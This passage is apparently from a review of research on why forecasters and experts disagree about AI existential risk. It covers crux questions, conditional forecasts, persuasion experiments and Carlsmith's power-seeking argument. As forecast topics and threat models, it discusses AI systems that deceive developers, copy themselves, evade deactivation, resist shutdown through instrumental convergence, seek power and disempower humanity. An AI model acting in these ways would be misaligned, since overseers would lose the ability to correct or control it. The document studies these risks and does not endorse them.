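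In the study's real pairs, the compromise probability has a large effect on the results. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). The question was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A yes would raise Yael's forecast to 30.5% and a no would lower it to 19.4%, while Blake's would hardly change either way. The study's formula gives an expected reduction in disagreement of 5.35%.

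Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The 5.35% reduction in disagreement uses a compromise of 22.2%, and it matches neither person's own expectation. With Blake's probability, the reduction is almost 10%, so Blake expects the answer to make Yael less worried. With Yael's probability, the disagreement grows very slightly, because Yael's two possible forecasts average out to the present one. Yael therefore expects the gap to stay about the same.

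Rosenberg and colleagues describe this reduction as about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between Blake and Yael. They seem to have calculated this by applying the percentage change in divergence to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point.

The strongest divergent crux depends even more on the compromise. The crux is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Riley, who put the risk at 30%, gave this a 20% chance and would drop to 15% if it happened. Claire, who put the risk at 0.0000001%, gave it a 1% chance. The expected disagreement grows by 10.33% with the compromise probability of 4.8%, but by only 0.3% with Riley's own 20%. Nearly all of the divergence therefore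 comes from averaging in Claire's 1%, even though the event would not change Claire's estimate of the risk.

VOD is still useful as the guess of a neutral observer who takes a value of P(C) midway between the two people's forecasts. But the conditional forecasts themselves better show why the two disagree, because VOD combines their disagreement about whether C will happen with their disagreement about what it would mean if it did.

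### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute developed another way of finding questions. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually rather than pairing them with opponents. Each interviewee built a conditional tree, a simple diagram that traces a path of events toward AI-caused extinction by 2100.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the chance of extinction, then thought of events by about 2030 that would change this estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. They chose one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. Still assuming this, they looked for another event by about 2050, and then for a third by about 2070. People who expected AI to advance quickly could choose earlier dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable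 questions.

A real path through the tree might begin with AI systems deceiving their developers, continue with the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and end with nobody having built a highly capable, reliably aligned AI. At each branch, the tree records how likely the event is and how much it multiplies the risk. The institute's staff wrote the precise questions after the interviews, so interviewees didn't have to.

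Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. Their trees therefore show more about what would further alarm people who are already worried than about what would reassure them.

Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration first screened them, spending about a minute on each. At this stage, five of the researchers' colleagues who knew concerned experts well represented those experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question that passed the screening, and 11 concerned experts each rated a few of these, chosen at random. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum VOI for some of the highest-scoring questions.

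| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without any human intending it, and experts judge the world's response ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
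| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system because it has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be practical and cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, experts agree that alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and, by the available tests and expert opinion, aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |

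The ranking is fragile, since only four to eight people rated each question and no difference between two questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' second-highest score depends on one person, for whom the question captured 25% of the maximum. This person gave the question a 0.5% chance of a yes, but a yes would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Without that person, the average would have been about 0.5% instead of 3.55%.

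The screening was unreliable too. Among the questions resolving by 2030, those the colleagues scored higher tended to get lower scores from the experts they were standing in for. The researchers had included one question picked at random from the bottom half of the screening, about AI systems making purchases on their own, and the experts rated it their second most informative for 2030. Some of the 62 or so questions left out of the longer survey may have been better than those included.

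McCaslin and colleagues also compared their interview questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two public forecasting platforms. The popular questions asked, for instance, whether an AI would pass a particular Turing test and whether language models would play chess well. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

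This comparison favors the interviews because most of the 13 interview questions had done well in a screening for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. Platform users mostly want to forecast events that interest them, and aren't looking for evidence about extinction. Two of the interview questions had done poorly in the screening, and they scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the platform questions. Interviews followed by screening evidently produced better questions than selection by popularity did, but the study can't show how much the interviews contributed. Putting a few hundred platform questions through the same screening would have been informative.

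### How reliable are conditional forecasts?

VOI, VOD and conditional trees all depend on conditional forecasts, but McCaslin and colleagues note that there is little experimental evidence on how accurate these forecasts are or how best to elicit them. Their accuracy is hard to check because, if an event never happens, nobody can tell whether the forecasts conditional on it were right.

Some combinations of answers are impossible. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 0.1% chance, some event a 5% chance, and extinction a 3% chance if the event happens. The chance that the event happens and extinction follows is then 5% × 3%, or 0.15%, which is more than the forecaster's total for extinction. The superforecasters often made this mistake at first, although they have unusual experience with probabilities. The survey software prompted them to revise their answers, but a person can make the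 numbers consistent by changing whichever one is easiest to change.

Answers also depend on how long people think. McCaslin and colleagues compared the superforecasters' one-minute judgments with the 20-minute judgments they made of the same questions about two months later. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two sets of VOI scores was 0.03. Every superforecaster's one-minute answers implied that the deep learning revenue question was completely uninformative, but it came second in the longer survey. The person who later gave it the 25% score had first given it 1.8%. For the 2050–2070 questions, the correlation was 0.99, largely because the same question had by far the highest score both times. Among the less informative questions, the correlations were 0.1 to 0.4.

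The adversarial collaboration had a similar problem. One of its questions asked whether AI would kill people in two separate incidents by 2030, with the second killing many more than the first. In the ten-minute version, the concerned camp's median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37%, up from a starting median of 25%. In the one-hour version, it was 17%. The same kind of event had gone from raising the camp's concern to slightly reducing it, perhaps because participants had more time to think about how governments would respond. Differences in wording may explain some of the change.

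The METR question also had two versions, which the researchers describe as only slightly different in wording. The concerned camp's median probability of a yes was 40% in the short version and 25% in the long one, while the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe after a yes was 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one. The other rankings from ten-minute forecasts deserve little weight unless the differences are large. Rosenberg and colleagues found that only a small number of questions reliably kept their rank after accounting for chance.

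A conditional question can also be read in two ways. The causal reading is about how much an event would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. The evidential reading is about what a person would conclude about the world after learning that the event had happened. For example, a strict AI law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also show that AI had become frightening enough for politicians to act. Someone who supported the law could therefore become more worried on hearing that it had passed.

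Most participants seem to have used the evidential reading. One concerned participant, Xander, would have become less worried after a year of more than 15% economic growth, because people would then have survived a year with very powerful AI. This is arguably the right reading for explaining a disagreement, since a crux depends on what people would learn from an answer. But the results therefore can't show which policies participants thought would help. If one member of a pair used the causal reading and the other the evidential one, their VOD would partly measure a misunderstanding about the question.

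People may also picture different events when they imagine a question resolving as yes. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned person may imagine a system that defies a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine a program that meets the definition on a technicality. James, a skeptic, objected that the METR question could resolve as yes even if the AI had the three abilities only "barely". Two people may therefore respond differently to a yes even if they agree about each specific event that could produce it.

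The imputed answers for "no" add another source of error, especially when a yes is likely. Suppose a concerned participant puts catastrophe at 21%, gives a testing law an 80% chance and says that the law would make no difference. The imputed forecast without the law is also 21%. If the participant had instead said 24% with the law, the imputed forecast without it would drop to 9%. A three-point change in one rough guess therefore moves the imputed answer by 12 points. Asking for both answers directly would have exposed such cases.

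Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one crux at a time, so their results don't show how the answers would combine. If two questions both ask about signs of rapid AI progress, the second answer may add little to the first. Other answers may reinforce each other, because a skeptic might explain away one bad event but not four. In either case, adding up the individual scores would give the wrong total.

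McCaslin and colleagues tested combinations of four of the superforecasters' highest-rated questions by having seven superforecasters give a forecast for each of the 16 possible sets of answers. On average, they put the chance of extinction at 0.94%. This rose to 6.21% if extinction-level pathogens became feasible and AI killed more than a million people with no effective response, a combination they gave a 2.8% chance. If all four answers were bad, the average rose to about 10%. These superforecasters could evidently imagine becoming as worried as many concerned people, but they thought the necessary combination of events was very unlikely.

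The exercise itself may have changed people's minds. The superforecasters' average had been about 0.25% in the earlier survey, and it rose entirely because two people roughly quadrupled their estimates. They may have been reacting to AI news in the intervening months or to thinking through the scenarios. Researchers need a comparison group to know how much the method changes the forecasts it measures, though such changes don't necessarily make it a bad method.

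Combinations are tedious to answer because each additional yes-or-no question doubles their number. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using large language models to write and filter questions, which would make the method take much less work. A model could also answer thousands of combinations, but its conditional forecasts couldn't replace those of the people whose disagreement needs explaining.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, raises a more basic objection to using single probabilities at all. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. In its example, one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. CSET recommends methods that keep both ends of that range. VOI uses a single probability, so it would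 assign no value to an answer that narrowed the range without changing the forecaster's best guess.

The numbers also don't include the reasoning behind them. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the collaboration did better than similar projects because it listed and measured cruxes, but its author still couldn't use the cruxes to improve their understanding of the world. This criticism is fair for the ten-minute forecasts, for which participants wrote only brief reasons, but less fair for the study as a whole. Participants also argued for two months on the study's forum and in calls, and at the end wrote down what they thought were the best arguments on each side.

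## Do the two sides misunderstand each other?

People may keep disagreeing because they haven't understood each other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side of the 2022 tournament changed the other's views much. Critics of the tournament blamed poor understanding, but they disagreed about who had misunderstood.

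Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, found that many of the others saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why this might be wrong. His main success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could understand cause and effect. That person softened after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, but McCluskey suspected that they had similar objections that never came up.

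In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, someone who had taken part in both the tournament and the 2023 study made the opposite complaint. This person thought most of the concerned camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious technical critiques. A biology expert admitted to copying everyone else's forecasts on the AI questions. Another commenter thought a ten-year-old could understand the arguments for AI extinction, and that skeptics simply found them implausible.

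If misunderstanding is the main problem, forecasts should converge once people have spent enough time on their opponents' arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study partly to test this.

### What each side thought the other believed

At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. They grouped the answers into themes and compared each camp's case for its own view with its opponents' version of that case.

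| Argument a camp gave for its own view | In the other camp's summary? |
|---|---|
| **Skeptics** | |
| Extinction by 2100 requires many things to go wrong | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples | Yes |
| People will probably manage to align or control AI | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | No |
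| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | No |
| **Concerned participants** | |
| Survival requires many things to go right | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology | Yes |
| AI is advancing quickly | Yes |
| AI systems will tend to seek power and self-preservation, whatever their goals | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard technical problem | Yes |
| Competition and short-term incentives make developers careless | Yes |

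Nine of the 12 arguments appear in both versions, which makes it unlikely that skeptics had never taken in the case for concern. But the omissions matter. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned camp's list, that several things must all go right for humanity to survive. If there are five such things and each has a 95% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 23%, even though each failure is unlikely. Someone who thinks only about how many things must go wrong could miss this. However, the study quotes only one concerned participant making the argument in these terms, so skeptics may not have heard it often.

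The concerned camp's two omissions were about AI's goals and the time available, both of which the researchers thought were helping to drive the disagreement. But the themes understate the camp's attention to these subjects. One concerned participant wrote that an AI might see no point in killing everybody, and another praised the skeptics' argument that fitting AI into the economy would cause delays.

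The survey was also an imperfect test of understanding. Participants were asked for the best arguments, so they could leave out one they understood but thought was bad. Skeptics often credited the other side with the precautionary argument that even an unlikely disaster deserves great caution, but concerned participants rarely gave that argument themselves. It is a good reason to worry about AI for someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, so the skeptics may have been naming the argument they found most persuasive rather than describing how their opponents think.

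Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how closely the lists resembled each other. A stricter test would mix concerned participants' real answers with skeptics' imitations and see whether the concerned camp could tell them apart. At least one skeptic, Blake, might have done well. Writing as a concerned participant, Blake complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

Nobody directly asked participants whether the other camp had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were not. Some participants added that their opponents had misunderstood them or got basic facts wrong.

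### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned camp became less worried. If the skeptics' low forecasts had come from ignorance of the arguments, their forecasts should have risen. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, and a sixth forecast rose only because it had first been mistyped, but four skeptics lowered theirs and the group's mean fell.

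Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. The study had begun shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, and regulators were starting to pay attention. One person went from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public mood made a slowdown of AI research more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

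The third person, who went from 21% to 18%, is harder to classify. This participant had mostly left regulation out of the original forecast but, after thinking about it more deeply, expected the US or the European Union to adopt some useful rules. The study required detailed forecasts about AI regulation, so taking part may have caused this change as much as the news did.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and the last gave no reason. The discussions may therefore have contributed to two or three of the drops, but there is little sign that skeptics persuaded the concerned camp to give up its position.

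Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he thought the misunderstanding hypothesis could be rejected, though he said readers might disagree. The study's wording is "moderate evidence against", which seems about right, mainly because the researchers had picked the skeptics for their low forecasts in the tournament. Anyone whom the tournament's arguments had persuaded to forecast a much higher risk was therefore ineligible for the skeptic group.

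Participants and readers argued about this under the Forecasting Research Institute post. One commenter thought that supporters of a long argument should trust it less if it fails to persuade smart, careful people after many hours. Another replied that failing to convince people selected for confident disagreement is much weaker evidence than failing to convince a random group. A third, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, answered that the result was still informative, because deeper engagement could have exposed holes in the skeptics' early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points, but it didn't. This seems a fair reading, but the result covers only committed skeptics, and someone new to the subject might respond quite differently.

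The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, but only about four of those were on calls with opponents. The rest included reading and forecasting. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, but nobody has tried it. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarize the other side's view, and that it may take longer to acquire. A generalist can correctly report the claim that alignment is a hard technical problem without knowing enough machine learning to judge whether it is true.

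### AI experts who don't know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers evidence for the misunderstanding hypothesis from a different population. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with statements about AI risk.

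One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI designing medicines and an AI trading shares would both get more done with extra computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Both might therefore seek resources and resist shutdown, even if nobody gave them those goals. Much of the case for AI catastrophe depends on this idea because it explains how an AI could become dangerous without being hostile to people.

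Only 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to think people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

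Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises, but the data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Much of the correlation could come from the AI safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, know these terms from their work, and strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. Calculating the correlation among the academics and engineers alone would test this.

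Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of them agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Similarly, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic concept in machine learning theory, though many presumably use it whenever they train a model.

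It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity causes low concern. An engineer who considers AI extinction far-fetched has little reason to read about it, so low concern could cause unfamiliarity, or both could depend on a person's job and colleagues. Field's results give some support to the opposite complaint, that the concerned camp understands the technology poorly, since the most concerned experts knew slightly less about the machine learning concepts. This evidence is also weak, because one of the concepts, Markov random fields, has little to do with today's language models.

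Unfamiliarity with the arguments could keep concern low among machine learning researchers in general, as Field suggests, since many of Field's respondents had never had a reason to look into the subject. But it explains little about the skeptics in the 2023 study, who had spent weeks on the arguments and named instrumental convergence among the best ones for concern. Their median forecast still ended at 0.12%.

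The two studies also measured different things. Field's respondents rated their agreement with general statements and gave no probability of catastrophe. A person can think that others exaggerate the danger and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Most of these experts (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

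### Experiments on exposure to the arguments

The best way to test whether unfamiliarity causes low concern is to show people the arguments and see whether their concern rises. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth, a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, was the comparison. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got far enough to be counted, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

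AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans that also found little change in people's views. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument for AI risk and answered again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points.

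Some of this movement was probably noise. The pollsters included a control "argument" that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Estimates also moved more when people answered with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. Presenting only one side may therefore exaggerate how much the arguments would move someone who heard both.

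*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a larger test of messages about AI, with 1,063 respondents. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing people, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. But a message can fail to mobilize people who believe it, so this result is weak evidence about whether the arguments change anyone's estimate of the risk.

The largest reported change came from a live event. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared answers from 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. The respondents' median estimate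 of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

That jump looks bigger than it was because people chose from seven broad ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title, so they may not be typical of people in general.

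The breakdown by prior familiarity is more useful. Among people who had heard a little about the arguments before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This pattern is consistent with the arguments having most of their effect the first time someone hears them. So is the small movement among the 2023 skeptics, who had been hearing the arguments since the tournament.

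However, Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and estimated risk before the talk. The less familiar people in this audience were apparently open to persuasion, but not more skeptical to begin with.

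## Do they reject different steps of the argument?

Someone can understand the case for AI catastrophe and still reject one of its steps. To find out which step, researchers need a list of premises, as in an argument map, and each person's probability for every premise. While working at Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave his own probability for each. Open Philanthropy then asked other people to give theirs.

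### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

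1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great harm, of more than about $1 trillion in total (65%).
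5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's reasons show where a skeptic might reject the argument. The second premise would be false if collections of narrow, specialized programs could do most of the work that people want from AI. The third is open to doubt because developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, though Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. The fourth requires people to have responded badly to the smaller accidents he expects to come first. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion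 in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control.

Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His own uncertainty therefore covered much of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned.

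The total isn't directly comparable with the forecasts in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues because it only covers the period up to 2070, leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and treats anything that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future as a catastrophe.

### Which premises the superforecasters rejected

The forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters assign probabilities to the same premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform before giving final forecasts in May 2023. Multiplying their medians gives 0.21%, about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's 5.1%.

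Logarithms can divide this gap among the premises, because they turn multiplication into addition. Carlsmith's probability for the fifth premise is eight times the superforecasters', and the base-10 logarithm of 8 is 0.903. His overall probability is 24.6 times theirs, and the logarithm of 24.6 is 1.391. The fifth premise therefore accounts for 0.903/1.391, or 65%, of the gap. A negative share means that the superforecasters gave the premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did.

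| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes great harm | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| 5. It disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
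| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **0.21%** | **24.6** | **100%** |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that powerful AI is coming and that making it safe will be hard, but they doubted that things would then get badly out of control. Combining their numbers for the first three premises with Carlsmith's for the last three gives an overall probability of 10%, twice his.

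The sixth premise, that a permanent AI takeover would be a catastrophe, depends partly on what the AI would do with the future and partly on what a person values. Unlike the other premises, Carlsmith considered it largely a philosophical question, and he saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it. Without this premise, the totals are 5.4% and 0.5%, so the two sides' estimates of the chance that humanity will lose control still differ tenfold.

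People may also have interpreted the premises differently. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers for two definitions of "strategic awareness". As a group, the superforecasters put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80%, but the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then at 40%. These answers are compatible, because APS systems need to excel only at some tasks, but the large difference suggests that the exact wording mattered a lot.

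### Other skeptics rejected other premises

Open Philanthropy had also invited a dozen reviewers, and their totals differed enormously. The answers of one reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, multiply to 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' figure, but his gap with Carlsmith comes mostly from different premises than theirs. His 15% for the third premise accounts for 39% of the gap, and his 30% for the first accounts for another 30%. The fifth premise accounts for only 11%. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select AI systems that don't seek power, and he doubted the usual claim that agents with almost any goal will want power.

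Another reviewer reached 0.5% despite agreeing exactly with Carlsmith on premises two, three and four. This reviewer expected powerful AI to take longer and thought people would probably regain control. The reviewer also gave the final premise only 50%, reasoning that AI systems that escaped correction would probably be only slightly misaligned and might even have better values than people.

These skeptics give similar overall probabilities but don't share a crux. Evidence that alignment is hard might change Garfinkel's estimate a lot but barely change that of the superforecasters, who already gave the third premise 58%.

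Nate Soares is at the other extreme, with a total of 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He used Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument, which has three premises: APS systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build, and the unsafe ones disempower humanity catastrophically. Carlsmith gave these premises 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%. The first premise accounts for about 10% of the gap between their totals, the second for 35% and the third for 55%.

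Carlsmith expects "warning shots", accidents serious enough to frighten people into taking precautions. Soares thinks AI is unlikely to pass through a stage in which it can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't wipe out humanity. He also doubts that people would heed a warning, since research that makes viruses more dangerous continued after Covid-19. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long that stage will last and how well people will use it.

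Even sympathetic readers of this exchange disagreed about the main crux. One thought it was whether training can reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend. Another called that a mistake and put more weight on whether developers can specify good goals and whether the world can coordinate.

### Does splitting the argument bias the answer?

Soares also objected to the method. He thought Carlsmith's estimates mostly illustrated the "multi-stage fallacy", in which someone breaks a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and ends up with a total that is too low. Someone who assigns 50% to every premise will get 12.5% from an argument with three premises and 1.6% from one with six, even if both describe the same events.

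Part of the problem is that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, that would be evidence that people are bad at controlling it, which should raise the probability of the next step. People may also hesitate to give any premise 95%, even when that is warranted. And a catastrophe can happen even if a premise is false, for instance if researchers build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

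Soares prefers to compare a list of things that must go wrong for catastrophe with a list of things that must go right for survival. Skeptics in the 2023 study left this argument out of their summaries. People also disagree about which outcome to treat as the default.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that assessing a claim without splitting it into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. In the exchange with Soares, his example of a claim that does need many steps is the prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the right number of premises depends on the argument, and that three was close to the minimum here. He also did not believe that routes outside his premises accounted for more than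 half of the risk.

He was less convinced by Soares's list of requirements for survival. People might survive even if powerful AI came soon, and a mediocre research community might solve alignment if the problem turned out to be easy. Such a list only works if each item is required, and the same is true of the list for catastrophe.

Carlsmith also reworked his argument with three premises, and again with every premise stated optimistically, and got about 5% each time. This is only weak evidence against the bias because, as he acknowledged, he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. A better test would randomly assign people to rate one, three or six premises and compare the overall probabilities.

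The superforecasters' overall forecast for the argument was 1%, about five times the product of their six medians. This gap doesn't necessarily support Soares, because medians can produce one without anyone making a mistake. Suppose an argument has two premises. Ann gives them 10% and 100%, Bob gives them 100% and 10%, and Cal gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But Ann's and Bob's own totals are both 10%, so the median total is 10%.

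This happens when people doubt different premises, as Carlsmith's reviewers did. It also limits the attribution in the table above, which explains the gap between Carlsmith and a composite forecaster who may not resemble any real one. The gap was only fivefold when measured by the overall forecasts. Researchers should calculate the shares separately for each person before looking for patterns.

The choice of premises also determines which disagreements can show up. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers nearly the same argument but separates the claim that AI systems will develop goals that conflict with people's from the claim that such systems will seek power. Carlsmith's third premise combines the two, so his list wouldn't distinguish a skeptic who expects AI to have conflicting goals but not seek power from one who expects its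 goals to be fine. The review also adds a claim that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, which affects whether tests can catch them misbehaving.

### Maps with many nodes

A chain of premises can't show alternative routes to the same outcome, or a single cause that affects several steps. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah tried to include both in a diagram of the main hypotheses in the debate over AI alignment. Its boxes contain claims, for example that AI capabilities will jump suddenly or that advanced AI will behave like an agent with goals. Arrows show which claims support others and which research programs depend on them. Cottier and Shah hoped the diagram would help researchers find and discuss their disagreements, but it has no probabilities and doesn't list every argument for or against each claim.

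The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project turned the diagram into a much larger model. Its members, including Cottier, drew on published debates and conversations with experts. They built linked sections on the routes to human-level AI, how fast it might then improve, whether safety research would help and how people might lose control. Their 2022 report came with software for entering probabilities and calculating their effects.

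Each project produced a useful inventory of the debate. But neither seems to have published a case in which two opponents used its map to find where they disagreed, so their value for locating cruxes is untested.

Filling in such a map would take even more work than making the combined forecasts that McCaslin and colleagues collected. Carlsmith's argument needs six probabilities, but a single yes-or-no claim that depends on five others in a map needs 32, many of which would probably be noise. As a practical compromise, two opponents could mark the few boxes where they most disagree and give probabilities only for those.

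### Skeptics who deny a step outright

Many public critics of the case for AI catastrophe have never assigned probabilities to its premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three common objections from the media as formal arguments. Two of the three don't clearly dispute any premise of the case for catastrophe.

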